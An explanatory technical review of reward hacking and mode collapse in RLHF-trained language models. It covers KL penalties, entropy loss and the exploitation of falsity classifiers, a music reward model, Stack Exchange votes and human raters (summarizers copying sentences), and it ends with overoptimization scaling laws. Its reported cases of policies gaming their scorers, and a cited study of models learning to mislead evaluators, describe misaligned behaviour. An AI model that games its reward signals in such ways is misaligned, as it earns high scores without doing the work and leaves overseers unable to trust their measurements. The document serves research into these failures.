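A policy that always writes the same text y has a KL of −log ρ(y). If the reference model gives that text a log-probability of −40, the penalty is 40β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 4, so the text would have to score more than 4 above the starting model's average for the collapsed policy to do better than the untrained one. At β = 0.005, one of the two values that Havrilla and colleagues give for their trlX runs, a lead of just over 0.2 is enough. The penalized objective can therefore explain total collapse when β is very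 small or the scores vary widely. With stronger penalties, it mostly explains a narrowing of topic or style.

Under the penalty, the odds between two texts with equal rewards stay the same as in the reference model, because the exponential factor is then 1. If one good review starts out 20 times as likely as another, it remains 20 times as likely at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of low diversity, since training never makes the rarer text more likely relative to the other. But the starting model already had this imbalance, so a policy that keeps it hasn't collapsed the way the "would you" policy did.

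This also limits the argument about tied outputs. Sinha and colleagues state that their equation still holds with KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected return. Once the objective includes a penalty, the equation must also include the penalty's effect. If the odds of A over B rise above the reference model's odds, A incurs a larger penalty than B, and training lowers the odds again. Sinha and colleagues later acknowledge that the penalty opposes collapse, though they stress that it needs careful tuning.

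GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Two texts are equally likely under the optimum if

r(a) + β · log ρ(a) = r(b) + β · log ρ(b)

Their method uses as an anchor a good text that is likely under the reference model. It then raises the rewards of other good but less likely texts until this equation holds. They report more variety without a loss of quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. The method needs a way to identify good texts, so it would also promote bad texts that a faulty scorer rated highly.

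### The Bayesian reading

In Korbak and Perez's Bayesian interpretation, the optimal policy π\* is the posterior, the distribution someone should hold after seeing the evidence, and penalized training moves the policy toward it. This is variational inference, in which statisticians adjust a distribution they can work with until it is as close as possible to one they can't sample from directly.

They use this to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about fine-tuning. Maximizing reward without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while methods that move a model toward a target distribution without maximizing reward work about as well as penalized reinforcement learning. In their view, penalized reinforcement learning succeeds because it matches a distribution, and the reward only specifies which one.

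On this view, collapse has two possible causes. The target may be too narrow, because β is too small or the scorer scores a few texts much higher than the rest, or the target may be varied enough but training fails to reach it. Better optimization makes the policy even narrower in the first case but should help in the second.

An experimenter could check whether the target is narrow or training went wrong by taking many samples from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β), as Ziegler and colleagues did to estimate the best attainable reward. If a few samples have nearly all the weight, the target is narrow. If the weight is spread widely and the trained policy still repeats one sentence, the collapse came from training. This check, like their estimate, fails when the target is too far from the reference model.

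The "would you" policy probably failed to optimize its objective. With or without a penalty, an optimal policy concentrates on outputs that score well, so it would not favor "would you" unless the training classifiers overrated that phrase.

Korbak and Perez acknowledge gaps in the Bayesian reading. It doesn't explain Anthropic's finding that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during training, and it gives little guidance on choosing β or other settings. It describes where training ought to end, but many small runs stopped or broke down long before that.

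### Do the updates themselves reduce variety?

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens along the way. They derived an approximate formula for how one update changes the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities. In simplified form, with A the token's advantage and L its log-probability minus the average log-probability,

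change in entropy ∝ −(average of A · L · π)

Entropy falls when the tokens that do better than expected are ones the policy already gave high probability. For example, a policy that gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the likelier token does better than expected and training moves the probabilities to 92% and 8%, the entropy falls to 0.28. If the rarer token does better than expected and the probabilities move to 88% and 12%, the entropy rises to 0.37.

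A good starting model already favors many of the outputs that earn a high reward, so its entropy usually falls during training. Where good outputs are rare at first, as they were for Casper and colleagues, the formula predicts that successful outputs will raise entropy until the policy has learned to produce them, after which entropy will start to fall. So the formula poorly explains the collapse of a policy that never succeeded, unless its classifiers were rewarding the wrong prompts.

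PPO can speed up the loss of entropy because it takes several steps on each batch of text. Petrenko and colleagues compared methods on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the smaller model on competition mathematics and both models on tasks that involve operating apps. GRPO, which made two passes through each batch, lost nearly 90% of its entropy. RLOO, a simpler method that used each batch for a single update, lost considerably less. Because GRPO narrowed the models' outputs, those trained with it on one task did poorly when they had to learn the other.

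Clipping slows the decline in entropy. According to a bound from Petrenko and colleagues, entropy after an update stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value with the usual clip range. PPO enforces the clip range only loosely, so real updates can exceed the bound. Small losses also accumulate. A policy that lost 20% of its remaining entropy in each of ten batches would have about 11% left.

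Raising only the upper clip limit, from 1.2 to 1.28, lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this and usually keeps more entropy. But in one experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO's entropy still collapsed, and Petrenko and colleagues traced the problem to number formats.

The training software was rounding its outputs to bfloat16, the compact format that had caused exploding ratios in small models. Taking the exponential enlarges upward rounding errors in the log-probabilities more than downward errors of the same size, so the measured ratios are too high on average. As a result, tokens that PPO is promoting reach the upper clip limit early and tokens it is suppressing reach the lower limit late, both of which reduce variety. When the researchers kept the outputs at full precision and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format,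 DAPO's entropy rose instead of collapsing. They suspect that some collapses in earlier papers were also rounding artifacts.

A policy with very low token entropy writes nearly the same thing each time it sees the same prompt. It could still answer different prompts differently, so low token entropy isn't quite the same as mode collapse.

Noise can also narrow a policy, even when the scores favor no output on average. Suppose two outputs are equally good, and random scoring errors shift their log odds by 0.2 in one direction or the other after each batch. After 100 batches, the log odds have typically moved by 0.2 × √100 = 2, which means probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The policy now samples one output less often, so that output's probability has fewer chances to recover. This calculation is simplified, since real updates shrink as the odds become lopsided, but it shows how a run could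 drift toward something as useless as "would you". Larger batches and a KL penalty both limit this drift.

### Turner and Einhorn's case against the advantage equation

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, blame the way PPO calculates advantages. In their example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two words start out equally likely. After each try, the program sets its estimate of the expected reward to the reward it just received and adds the advantage to the sampled word's logit.

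| Sampled word | Expected reward before | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| party | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| wedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% |

Each time the model switches from one word to the other, the gap between their logits grows by another 0.5. Training keeps reinforcing "wedding" for the same reward, so its probability approaches 100% even though "party" is only somewhat worse.

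Turner and Einhorn propose subtracting a separate estimate for each word instead of one for the whole situation. The first "wedding" gets an advantage of 1 and the first "party" gets 0.5. After that, each reward matches its estimate, so the advantages are zero and training stops with "wedding" at 62% probability.

In this simple case, the proposed method multiplies each word's starting probability by e^r. This gives the optimum of ordinary KL-penalized training with β = 1, so the method is still sensitive to reward scale. For one action worth 10 and another worth 100, the post gives final probabilities of 0.02% and 99.98%, but adding the rewards to the logits would produce odds of more than 10^39 to 1. The policy would have effectively collapsed, even though the better action's logit would be finite.

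The experiments used a three-layer transformer with a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". It played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate. With PPO, the model learned this almost immediately and then almost always alternated. With the new equation, the average probability of alternating across ten trials rose above 90% and then slowly fell to about 70% over 10,000 rounds of training.

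This may not be an improvement. Turner and Einhorn thought the policy might be moving toward giving every strategy the same probability, which would mean it was gradually unlearning the reward. The results also changed with details such as whether the program normalized advantages. Turner and Einhorn had hoped to compare the methods on pretrained language models playing text adventures, but couldn't because the models never learned to play.

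Commenters disputed the diagnosis. One wrote that the advantage was defined correctly, that the oscillation came from estimating the expected reward with a learning rate of 1, and that too little exploration caused collapse. Turner replied that the new equation converges even with a constant learning rate, so the oscillating estimate did cause the collapse in the example.

The arithmetic supports the commenter on one point, that collapse doesn't require an oscillating estimate of the expected reward. Suppose "wedding" is at 73% and the program uses the exact expected reward, 0.865. "Wedding" still gets an advantage of 0.135 and "party" gets −0.365, so training widens the gap whichever word the model samples. Collapse follows from maximizing reward without a penalty, and the new equation avoids it by giving training a different final policy as its target.

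Another commenter thought that people prefer KL and entropy penalties partly because the policy they lead to is easy to work out. The commenter also mentioned Q-Prop, an earlier method that also made the baseline depend on the action. It was meant to make updates less noisy, with a correction to keep the final policy the same. Later researchers found that the baseline had barely reduced the noise and that the method's benefit came from a bug.

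People also disagreed about whether collapse is bad. One commenter argued that a policy choosing between saving a life and murder should never choose murder. That objection is fair for actions with a clear right answer, but weaker for film reviews, where a reader may like thousands of different texts about equally and a gap of 0.1 in the score may mean nothing.

### Which causes depend on model size?

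The objective-based explanation predicts collapse at any model size, because the formulas contain the rewards, the reference model's probabilities and β, but not the number of parameters. A larger policy may even get closer to a narrow optimum because it can represent that optimum more accurately. Zheng and colleagues saw pattern collapse in a fluent 7-billion-parameter model, which fits this explanation because the repeated patterns scored well and a KL penalty prevented them.

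The entropy formula also applies to large models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 is more than 200 times the size of the GPT-2 that most newcomers trained, and its outputs narrowed under GRPO too. Model size matters less than how many steps the program takes on each batch, where it clips the ratios and how it rounds its numbers.

Oscillating estimates and random drift depend much more on noisy runs. In Turner and Einhorn's example, a single sample resets the expected reward. With 256 samples per batch and a value head that learns slowly, one unusual text would hardly change that estimate. Hobbyists training on one graphics card often used smaller batches, and many used scorers that could barely distinguish one bad output from another. A large model trained the same way could also drift, so the noise matters more than the parameter count.

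On this evidence, the "would you" collapse looks more like a noisy or unstable run than the result of successful optimization. Confirming this would require repeating the run with several seeds and larger batches while recording the reward. If the reward stayed low and different seeds collapsed onto different words, drift would be the likely cause. If every seed collapsed onto "would you" as the reward rose, the classifiers would be the first thing to check.

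## How did policies exploit the classifiers, reward models and raters that scored them?

Casper and colleagues, whose policy collapsed onto "would" and "you" in one experiment, also tried to make a much larger model state falsehoods. Their GPT-2-large policies wrote a few opening words, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-002 (a version of GPT-3) completed them, and a classifier scored the completion for falsity. The scores rose in every version of the experiment they report, but whether the completions were actually false seems to have depended on where the classifier's labels came from.

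### Classifiers: falsehoods that weren't claims

The first classifiers were trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of 5,779 true and 5,768 false claims. On claims held back from training, they correctly classified 78% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. They labeled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, compared with 95% of the completions generated after PPO training.

Casper and colleagues read the completions and found no tendency toward untruth. In one run, the policy wrote strings of insults and profanity, and GPT-3 added more of the same. In the other, it wrote the openings of lurid crime reports, which GPT-3 continued with more violence and unrelated words. Most of this text made no claim that could be true or false, but the classifier had only those two labels.

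To remedy this, the researchers built CommonClaim, a dataset of 20,000 statements written by GPT-3. Two people labeled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, a category for opinions, vague remarks and obscure facts. Policies trained against the resulting classifiers raised the share of "false" completions from 30% to 74%. Their prompts were mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia, and the completions touched on themes common in political misinformation.

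A further test by Casper and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that the "neither" label made the classifier harder to exploit. They had ChatGPT label the same 20,000 statements with the same three labels, then trained a third set of classifiers on its labels. ChatGPT's labels matched the human ones 54% of the time.

| Source of labels | Held-out accuracy (true / false / neither) | Labeled false before PPO | Labeled false after PPO | What the completions were like |
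|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 78% / 75% / no such label | 61% | 95% | Abuse and violent stories |
| People | 90% / 44% / 19% | 30% | 74% | Political, often garbled |
| ChatGPT | 87% / 63% / 58% | 17% | 76% | Abuse, or jumbled programming terms |

The ChatGPT-based classifiers had the third label, "neither", and were trained on GPT-3's own text. They recognized "neither" statements much better than the classifiers based on human labels, which found only 19% of them, fewer than random guessing would. The policies still exploited the ChatGPT-based classifiers as easily as the CREAK ones, so accuracy on ordinary statements is evidently a poor predictor of accuracy on the strange text that a policy will find.

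Casper and colleagues credit the human labels for the better result, but the human-labeled data contained hardly any politics. None of the statements labeled false mentioned Republicans, one mentioned Democrats, and one mentioned Obama. The researchers think their classifiers had generalized to a new topic. The policy might equally have found a topic on which the classifiers were unreliable, and in one supposedly false completion, nominees "typically purchase steroids have tonsil". Nobody counted how many completions were actually false, so the evidence that the human labels worked better comes only from reading samples.

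A classifier can also reward the wrong thing in readable text. In OpenAI's 2019 sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained on the product-review classifier with one trained on human choices of the happiest continuation. Raters preferred the second policy's text in 77% of cases. The classifier rewarded text that sounded like a satisfied customer, which is a poor substitute for a happy continuation of a story. No single sample would have shown this problem as plainly as "easily easily easily" showed the earlier one.

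### A learned reward model: tunes that repeated one note

From November 2019 to January 2020, the independent researcher Gwern tried to improve GPT-2's poetry and music with OpenAI's released code. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how the project failed. He soon gave up on the poems because they took too long to judge and each was broken in its own way. The music was folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes melodies as plain text.

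He listened to about ten seconds of each of two tunes, picked the better one, and repeated this until he had roughly 7,400 ratings. A reward model learned from his choices, PPO trained the policy against the reward model, and he rated new samples before the next round. He completed about 23 rounds.

Gwern wanted less repetition, among other things, and expected this to be easy to teach because the same token twenty times in a row is easy to detect. But run after run ended in tunes that had a normal title and time signature followed by one note, or a short figure, repeated to the end. Each run typically settled on a single pattern. Gwern marked it as bad and retrained the reward model, and a day or two later the next run settled on a different one.

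The patterns seemed to become more complex over the rounds as the reward model improved. Random drift wouldn't produce that trend, so exploitation is a better explanation.

Gwern blamed the reward model, and suggested several reasons why it had learned so little:

- He had too few ratings. OpenAI had needed 60,000 for summarization.
- His pairs were unrelated tunes, while OpenAI's raters compared continuations of the same passage. Two texts with the same opening differ in fewer ways, so each choice carries more information. He compares this to using identical twins in an experiment.
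- The reward model was the smallest GPT-2, which seemed unable to recognize exact repetition as a general fault.
- Automatic ratings may have swamped his own. A script failed any tune that wouldn't play or that contained a known bad pattern, and it supplied about 18,000 of the final 25,500 comparisons. The reward model may therefore have learned mainly to spot broken notation.

The script has another fault, which he doesn't mention. He meant it to record a tie when both tunes were broken, but if the first tune is broken, the published version gives the win to the second without checking the second. The script shuffled the tunes, so this added noise rather than a consistent bias, but some of the repetitive tunes still went into the data as winners.

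He also proposed that the reward model should give each tune its own quality score instead of only picking a winner. In Ziegler and colleagues' formula, the reward model already scores each of the four options separately, and training converts those scores into probabilities of being chosen, so the lack of such a score can't explain the failure.

OpenAI's rule of giving a fixed reward of −1 to continuations without a well-placed period also penalized good music. Most ABC tunes contain no periods, so nearly every tune got −1, regardless of how it sounded. Gwern found the cause only when he reread the paper to understand how the reward model could be so wrong. He then removed the rule.

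### Why a stronger penalty didn't save the tunes

Gwern first loosened the KL penalty because it seemed to prevent the policy from exploring. He lowered the starting β from 0.15 to 0.02 and raised the target from 6 nats to 25. His tunes could be up to 256 tokens long, so 25 nats was only about 0.1 per token, compared with 0.25 for OpenAI's 24-token continuations. When the collapses continued, he returned to a stronger penalty like OpenAI's. The run then remained stable for a long time before suddenly collapsing.

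Policies may have repeated phrases because repetition adds little to the KL penalty. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the reference model, GPT-2, also gives another repeat a high probability. If it gives each repeat a probability of 99% and the policy gives it 99.9%, two hundred repeats add only 1.8 nats, which reduces the reward by less than 0.3 at β = 0.15. The penalty is substantial only for the first few repeats, before the reference model gives the pattern a high probability.

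Gwern cut the batch size from 512 to 18 to fit the training onto two consumer graphics cards. At that size, OpenAI's controller would need about 1,900 batches to double β, which is far too slow to stop an abrupt collapse. Small batches also make updates noisier, and some of the instability may have come from that noise rather than from the reward model.

For a final test, he stopped a run before he expected it to collapse and compared its tunes blind with those of the original model. He preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, a difference from half that could be due to chance. Stopping early had avoided the worst tunes, but training against the reward model had produced no improvement he could hear.

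### A learned reward model: backticks without code

A larger and more fluent model had a similar problem. *StackLLaMa* (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023) used TRL to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* used Stack Exchange votes, rather than hired raters, to determine which of two answers users preferred, and trained its reward model on 100,000 such pairs. The policy started from a model already fine-tuned on Stack Exchange text.

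In some runs the reward suddenly jumped. According to the project's guide, *StackLlama*, the policy was then writing mostly three backticks, over and over. Three backticks mark the beginning or end of a block of code. Answers with code tend to rank higher on Stack Exchange, so the backticks had been a useful sign of a good answer until the policy began writing them without any code.

The guide calls the problem fairly rare and says that the KL penalty should counteract it, but it gives no counts and doesn't compare different values of β. Gwern's runs are a reason for caution, since a string of backticks may also incur little KL penalty once it has started. The guide's observation that a sudden jump in reward is a good reason to read the samples is more useful in practice.

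A policy could exploit the same preference less conspicuously by adding unnecessary code to every answer. It could also exploit a preference for longer answers. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that reward correlates strongly with length and that PPO consistently makes outputs longer. Zheng and colleagues, for example, saw longer replies in their collapsed 7-billion-parameter model. Some long answers are better because they contain more, so it is hard to tell from one answer whether the policy has learned to explain or to pad.

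### Human raters: summaries that copied

Copying by OpenAI's GPT-2 summarizers is the most convincing case of a fluent exploit, if it counts as one. Ziegler and colleagues trained the models to summarize Reddit posts or CNN and Daily Mail articles, using 60,000 human choices, each among four summaries. The models ended up copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

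Raters preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Judged by these ratings alone, the policy, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, was far better than people at summarizing.

Two checks suggested a different conclusion. The researchers measured how many of the policy's sentences appeared word for word in the source, and had raters compare its summaries with the text's first three sentences, which can be taken without using a model. Those three sentences beat the policy's summaries, with 55% of the wins on Reddit and 60% on news. They also beat the human-written summaries by more than the policy did, with 97% and 89% of the wins.

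The policy copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". On news articles, the rate fell from 78% to 1.4% when the article began with a label and a colon. However, the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so these drops don't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

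### Accuracy or a shortcut?

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but no instructions against copying. GPT-2 occasionally copied before PPO training. Those summaries were accurate, and PPO made them more common.

The accuracy figures support this. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, and OpenAI also published how many sentences were new, from which the copying rates here follow:

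| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| PPO only | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
| SFT only | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then PPO | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made the result false, so the model that copied would be the better choice for anyone who mainly wanted true summaries.

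But accuracy doesn't explain why raters preferred copied summaries to ones written by people, because the researchers found the human summaries accurate and thought they captured the main point better. Their second explanation is that raters wanted to work fast and used a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it." Raters can spot a copied sentence in seconds, but they have to read the whole post to check whether a paraphrase is true.

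Some agreement rates are consistent with raters sharing the shortcut for summaries and researchers not using it. On Reddit summaries, two raters chose the same option out of four 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher did so 38% of the time. On the sentiment task, two raters agreed 38% of the time, and a rater and a researcher 44%. However, the margins of error are as large as five percentage points, and the paper's main text gives the 46% as the agreement between raters and researchers.

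The quality checks may have made it easier for raters to take shortcuts undetected. The labeling company mixed in test questions with known answers, which used text from the original GPT-2. As the policy changed, its summaries looked less and less like the test questions, so a rater could in principle have told them apart. By the time the company identified a careless rater, some of that person's choices might already have been used to train the reward model.

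The human summaries might also have lost for reasons other than exploitation. The program cut every source to 500 tokens, so a person's summary of a full news article could mention facts from the missing part, which raters had been told to reject. That can't be the main reason, because human summaries did even worse on Reddit posts, which tend to be shorter. Summary length could also matter, since the policy's summaries had to be 55 to 75 tokens long, while people could write a single short line. The researchers didn't test either possibility.

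Both of the researchers' explanations are probably true. Raters had a good reason to prefer copies to GPT-2's frequent falsehoods, and a rule of thumb formed on those comparisons would also favor copies over good human summaries. Only the second effect is exploitation, because the policy earned a higher reward than its summaries deserved when that rule worked less well than the raters or the researchers assumed.

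Starting from an SFT model cut copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, but raters still preferred the copying policy to the SFT-then-PPO one, by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news. The copying policy was also far more accurate. It's unclear why SFT reduced copying so much, because before PPO the SFT model copied only slightly less than the original GPT-2 on Reddit posts and twice as often on news.

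### When new ratings make things worse

Fresh human ratings are a good defense against gibberish, because a person will reject a string of backticks and the next reward model will learn to score it low. OpenAI's summarization runs collected ratings throughout training for this reason. But the same process reinforced copying. As the policy copied more, raters saw and chose more copied summaries, which gave the reward model more training data that favored copying.

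Ziegler and colleagues knew their evaluation had the same weakness, because the same pool of raters trained the policy and judged it. A high win rate shows that training satisfied those raters, but not that they were judging the right thing. The researchers' own reading and the comparison with the first three sentences exposed the gap.

However, policies may learn to fool people less readily than some results suggest. A later paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training made models more convincing to human evaluators without making them more correct. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reran one of the paper's settings, in which a general reward model scored answers to questions about long texts. With a newer Llama model and some small fixes, the reward hacking disappeared, though the model learned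 little of use. After two more bugs were fixed, training appeared to greatly improve the model's actual accuracy.

The re-examination also found that the original programming experiment had truncated about 35% of the prompts before the policy received them. A policy can't solve a problem when it has only part of it, so any reward it gains must come from something else. The reviewers didn't rerun that experiment, and its result could still hold. By contrast, anyone can compare the sentences from OpenAI's summarizers with the source and confirm that the policy copied.

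### What a KL penalty can and can't catch

The penalty works well against text that is very unlikely under the reference model. In the earlier invented example, a junk string scored 6 higher than a fluent text but was 80 nats less likely, so any β above 6/80, or 0.075, kept the fluent text ahead.

Suppose a copied summary scores 1 higher than a paraphrase and is only 5 nats less likely under the reference model. The penalty keeps the paraphrase ahead only if β is above 1/5, or 0.2. OpenAI used 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Its summarizers copied more on news, despite the larger β. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of β, but the stronger penalty didn't prevent copying.

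Raising β further can also suppress real improvements. A better summary with the same 1-point lead and the same 5 nats of drift would lose to the ordinary paraphrase at the same β as the exploit, because the penalty depends only on how likely the text is under the reference model.

How easily people notice an exploit is separate from how many nats of KL divergence it adds. Gwern could recognize a tune made of one repeated note within seconds, but the KL penalty hardly affected it. A filter for repeated tokens would have caught it. Copying is also easy to measure, but the experimenter has to suspect it first, and true, grammatical summaries with a 96% win rate give no reason to.

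## What did measurements of reward-model overoptimization find?

The 2019 OpenAI summarizers' copying was not apparent from their reward scores. In 2020, Ziegler and several others from that team worked with new colleagues at OpenAI to measure how far a reward model's scores could diverge from human judgment. They trained a series of policies, each optimized more strongly against the reward model, and asked people to judge the summaries from each.

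### Human judges against a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They supervised their raters more closely than OpenAI had in 2019. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the raters are less likely to have relied on hurried shortcuts.

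They varied the strength of optimization by training policies with different KL penalties. The weaker the penalty, the further the policy moved from its SFT starting point. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but beyond a certain point raters liked them less even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

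The appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* prints samples from a policy that had drifted about 250 nats from the starting model. The summaries were around 50 tokens long, so the drift was roughly 5 nats per token, which means a typical token was about 150 times as likely under this policy as under the starting model. The summaries were badly written, but each still conveyed roughly what its post was about. A post by someone who wants to learn gymnastics became "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by complaints about the consequences. Posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent got nearly the same template, with the same misspellings, the same three question marks and a vulgar demand for change.

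Most of the samples also end in a plea such as "pls halp", and another test in the appendix suggests why. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original summary only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. More than half of the Reddit posts came from a relationships forum, where a request for advice often belongs in the summary, so the smaller model had probably learned to overrate such requests. The template policy was trained against an earlier reward model of the same size, so it is likely but not certain that this explains the pleas.

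Overoptimization also occurred with ROUGE, which isn't a learned reward model. Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they chose summaries with a reward model.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Mapping the whole curve with human raters would have required a very large number of comparisons. So Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

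The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. After SFT on human demonstrations, they answered a wide range of written instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized them against the proxies in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without any KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, and its KL from the original policy follows from n alone:

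KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers comes to about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 to about 10.

One of the questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, larger values of n gave these answers:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
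| 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Every answer is readable because each is an ordinary sample from the SFT model. The proxy score never falls as n grows, but the gold score goes up and down. Its trend becomes clear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scored "pothole" above the right answer, "sponge".

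A gold reward model is therefore a convenient substitute for human judgment, but it makes its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. For example, if the gold model had given copied summaries high scores, as the raters did, its scores would not have revealed the copying.

### The fitted laws

Gao and colleagues expressed distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. For best-of-n, the gold score fitted

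R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score relative to the initial policy, whose score is set to zero. Gold scores are scaled to have a variance of 1. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves and depend on the proxy and its training data. This β is not the KL coefficient, which is also written β and was zero in most of the PPO runs.

To find the peak of the second law, set its slope to zero:

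α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gain then peaks at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL of about 20 nats. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), or about 12.2, which is a KL of about 148 nats.

| KL from the starting policy (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 0.00 |
| 250 | −1.65 |

With these constants, a policy at 6 nats, TRL's old default target, would have 88% of the greatest possible gain. The curve is quite flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early gives up little of that gain.

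Under the second law, whatever the constants, the entire gain is lost when d reaches e times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues also found that without a penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Together, these results imply that a run whose gold score peaks at step 1,000 loses its whole improvement by about step 2,700. This estimate combines two approximate fits, but it explains why leaving a run on overnight could ruin it.

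The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106, so a slightly better proxy can be optimized much further before the peak.

The best-of-n law has the stronger support. Gao and colleagues chose its form using results up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They also tested whether the reinforcement-learning law could extrapolate from low to high KL, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose its form. That law also can't be right very close to zero KL, where its slope becomes infinite. Neither law described the proxy scores well.

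Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects for both quality and noise, so the gold score rises on average half as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from text like the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy rewards length even where extra words make an answer worse. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error accounts for most of the β term.

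### What changed with data and model size

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, α for reinforcement learning was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they barely distinguished good answers from bad ones.

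More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Hobbyists with few ratings therefore couldn't make up for the shortage by training longer on the same ones.

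Policy size seemed to have little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and improved less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. Gao and colleagues saw similar results with a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model and a 3-billion one. This suggests that a weak reward model matters more than a weak policy, though two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

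These models were similar to the ones hobbyists used. GPT-J is the same size as the larger policy, and many of the proxies were smaller than the smallest GPT-2. The paper appeared in October 2022, before most of the trlX results, so among the runs on small open models, essentially only those from 2019 to 2021 could have foreshadowed it. By then, OpenAI had already published its 2020 measurement.

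### Why didn't a KL penalty raise the curve?

Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several strengths of KL penalty. At a given KL, a penalty raised the proxy score but didn't change the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Penalized runs leveled off at a lower KL, much like runs stopped early.

This result is compatible with OpenAI's 2019 experiment, where removing the penalty produced "easily easily easily". In that experiment, the policies with and without a penalty trained until they were at very different distances from GPT-2, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance. A penalty can prevent gibberish by keeping the policy close to its starting point and still give no better text than an unpenalized run stopped at that distance.

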